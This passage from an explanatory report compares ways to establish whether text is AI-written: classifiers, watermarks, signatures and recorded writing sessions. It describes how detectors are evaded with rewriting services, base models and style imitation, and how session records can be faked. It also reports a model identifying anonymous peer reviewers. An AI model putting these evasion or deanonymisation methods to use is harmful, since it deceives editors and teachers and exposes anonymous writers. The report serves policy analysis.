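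A classifier can still flag AI-generated text after an ordinary rewrite, because the new version still reads like a chat model's writing. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had a Gemini model rework 642 published abstracts. When the model wrote a new abstract from the article, Pangram flagged 97% and GPTZero about 85%. When it only rewrote the existing abstract, Pangram flagged 64% to 80%. Pangram would therefore probably flag the heat-pump article from the laptop, even though the article has no watermark.

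This advantage depends on the launderer using an ordinary chat model. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that GPTZero and Pangram often classified text from open base models as human, but not text from the chat versions of the same models. Karr and colleagues also ran their AI-written abstracts through a commercial rewriting service made to fool detectors, after which Pangram and GPTZero missed more than 96% of them. The team did not check whether the rewritten abstracts still made scientific sense. The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* reports that three detectors caught nearly all plain AI text but did much worse when the models had five samples of an author's writing to imitate.

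People can use open-weight models to defeat classifiers too, but they have to choose the tool more carefully. A classifier's developers can also retrain it on text that currently evades it, while a watermark's designers can't make a similar fix for text already in circulation.

#### Errors on human writing

Averages for the best detectors hide large differences between products and kinds of writing. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 public detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers wrote before ChatGPT existed. False-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%, and detectors that relied only on word predictability flagged practically everything. After human editors polished the manuscripts, one detector's false-positive rate rose from 25% to 32% and another's fell from 17% to 8%. The researchers did not test Pangram or GPTZero, and one of them works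 for the company that did the editing.

Commercial detectors also disagree. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), GPTZero classed as human 108 of 500 news articles that Pangram had classed as AI. Results also depend on which labels an institution counts as AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found few false positives among essays from before ChatGPT when it counted only the label "AI", but Pangram's false positive rate was much higher when it counted "mixed" too.

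The larger problem for students is that a classifier can correctly identify AI wording and still lead to an unfair accusation. Karr and colleagues' light rewrites preserved the writers' own research and argument, and many universities allow that kind of help. A student who openly uses a model to polish an essay is more likely to be flagged than one who has it write the whole essay and then pays for a rewriting service.

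#### Why the Code calls these methods immature

The Code of Practice calls this approach forensic detection and makes it optional. It says such methods were "not deemed mature enough" to meet the AI Act's quality requirements, but gives no figures. The test results suggest some reasons for that judgment, including the methods' weakness against rewriting services.

Classifiers' error rates are also harder to guarantee. A watermark's designer can calculate its false-positive rate in advance, but a classifier's rate has to be measured on sample texts and may not hold elsewhere. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) set its thresholds for a 1% false-positive rate on benchmark text and got higher rates on real web pages. The errors clustered by website, apparently because page templates triggered the detector. A publisher wrongly flagged once may therefore be flagged repeatedly,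 and checking more of its articles won't correct the mistake.

The Code also asks that a signatory's forensic tool recognise text from the signatory's own model, not just detect that AI wrote it, even after someone has stripped the mark. Desai and colleagues asked chat models to name the developer behind texts from 34 models. Claude Fable 5.2 was right for nearly all texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for only 35% of those from eight other developers. It attributed nearly all texts from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 to Claude, possibly because Moonshot trained Kimi on Claude's output. A forensic tool that made the same mistake would lead editors to attribute Kimi's articles to Anthropic's model.

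The Code's assessment predates these results. Its drafters might now judge detection of unaltered AI text less harshly, but deliberate rewriting remains a problem.

### Signing what a person wrote

Log search and classifiers look for evidence that a machine wrote a text. A publisher can instead provide evidence of a text's origin by signing it. The publisher's software hashes the text and combines the result with a secret key to produce a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature belongs to that publisher and that exact text. The signature is lost when someone copies the text as plain text, but the publisher can keep the signature on its website, where a reader can compare the copy with the original. A quotation or a copy with corrected typos would fail the check.

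A signature proves that whoever holds the key vouches for the text, not that a person wrote it. The owner of the laptop could sign the heat-pump article, and the signature would be valid. A signed result from a watermark detector, which the Code requires signatories to provide on request, would not help much either, because a laundered article also tests negative.

Recorded writing sessions are meant to fill this gap. An editing program can store each keystroke, pause and deletion, then sign the record together with the finished text. A teacher or editor can replay the record to see whether the text was written sentence by sentence or pasted in all at once. Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts, revision histories and the author's explanation of the work before accusing anyone.

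People can fake these records. Someone can read Claude's article from a phone and type it into the recording program, which takes about 15 minutes for 600 words at 40 words a minute. That might put off a hurried student, but a content farm would more likely use a script that types with plausible pauses and mistakes. A locked-down computer can block the script but not the phone, so a reliable record needs someone in the room to watch the writer. Even a genuine session shows only who chose the words, since a person can write every sentence of a story whose plot came from a model.

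#### Why one unsigned source does no harm to the rest

With signatures, a reader trusts a text because its author or publisher signed it, and an unmarked model cannot add *Le Monde*'s signature to an article. If another newspaper signs nothing, or publishes machine-written articles under its own name, the reader has as much reason to trust *Le Monde* as before. Each publisher supplies its own assurance, so signing, unlike marking, is not a weakest-link good.

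The editor in the earlier example has 1,000 texts, half of them AI-written. We now assume that for one in 20 signed texts, the signer used a model and denied it.

| Human-written texts with a signature | Signed texts that people wrote | Unsigned texts that are AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| 190 of 500 | 95% | 61% |
| 450 of 500 | 95% | 90% |

The 95% figure depends on the signers' honesty. It would stay the same even if every AI text came from a model that runs on a laptop and adds no mark, as long as no more signers lied as a result.

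Signatures can bring back the weakest-link problem in two ways. A newspaper that signs articles by a hundred freelancers is only as reliable as its checks on the least honest of them. And if reading software shows the same "human-written" badge for any of 50 certifying bodies, cheats will use the least strict one. Readers can avoid this only if they can see who vouched for a text and know something about that party's record. An individual who can make a new key in a minute also loses little if caught misusing the old one. Signatures therefore work best for institutions with a reputation to protect.

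#### Writers who cannot sign, or should not

The main drawback, shown in the last column of the table, is that unsigned text becomes more suspect as more people sign, even when its writer is honest and has good reasons for not signing.

An anonymous writer could sign with a key that isn't tied to a name, but the key would link everything they signed with it. Their writing style may already identify them. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 more than 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, with no list of candidates and no web access. The model correctly named the reviewer for 55% of them. Across the study's public texts, when the model reported confidence of 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time. People who have published little are much harder to identify. The model identified the writer of 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts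 in the same forum over the previous year, but only 2% of comments by users who hadn't posted there in that time.

One defence is to have a model reword the text. In a smaller set of private reviews, this reduced the share of writers that two other models could identify from about 41% to about 15%. But the reworded text may then carry a watermark, or a classifier may flag it as machine-written, so a whistleblower who disguises their style could make a true account look fake. A recording of the writing session would expose the original wording and any names they had deleted.

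A newspaper can reduce the problem by checking a source's identity privately and putting its own signature on the article. *Inspectable AI for Science* (2026) describes a partial technical alternative for papers under anonymous review, a log of AI use that replaces prompts and responses with hashes and removes times and machine names. A reviewer can check that a given text matches the log without learning who wrote it. The log does not show whether the author also used a model without recording it.

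Other writers lack the tools. The software for making a signature can be free, but someone has to check the signer's identity. Recording a writing session requires a suitable program and a private computer, which excludes people who write by hand or share a phone. People who dictate, or who write in Polish and have Claude translate, would produce records that look much like cheating. Those who use translation could sign both the original and the translation and explain how they worked, but an editor would have to read the explanation. A newspaper can vouch for a staff reporter's work, but a first-time author sending an unsolicited article usually has nobody to do so.
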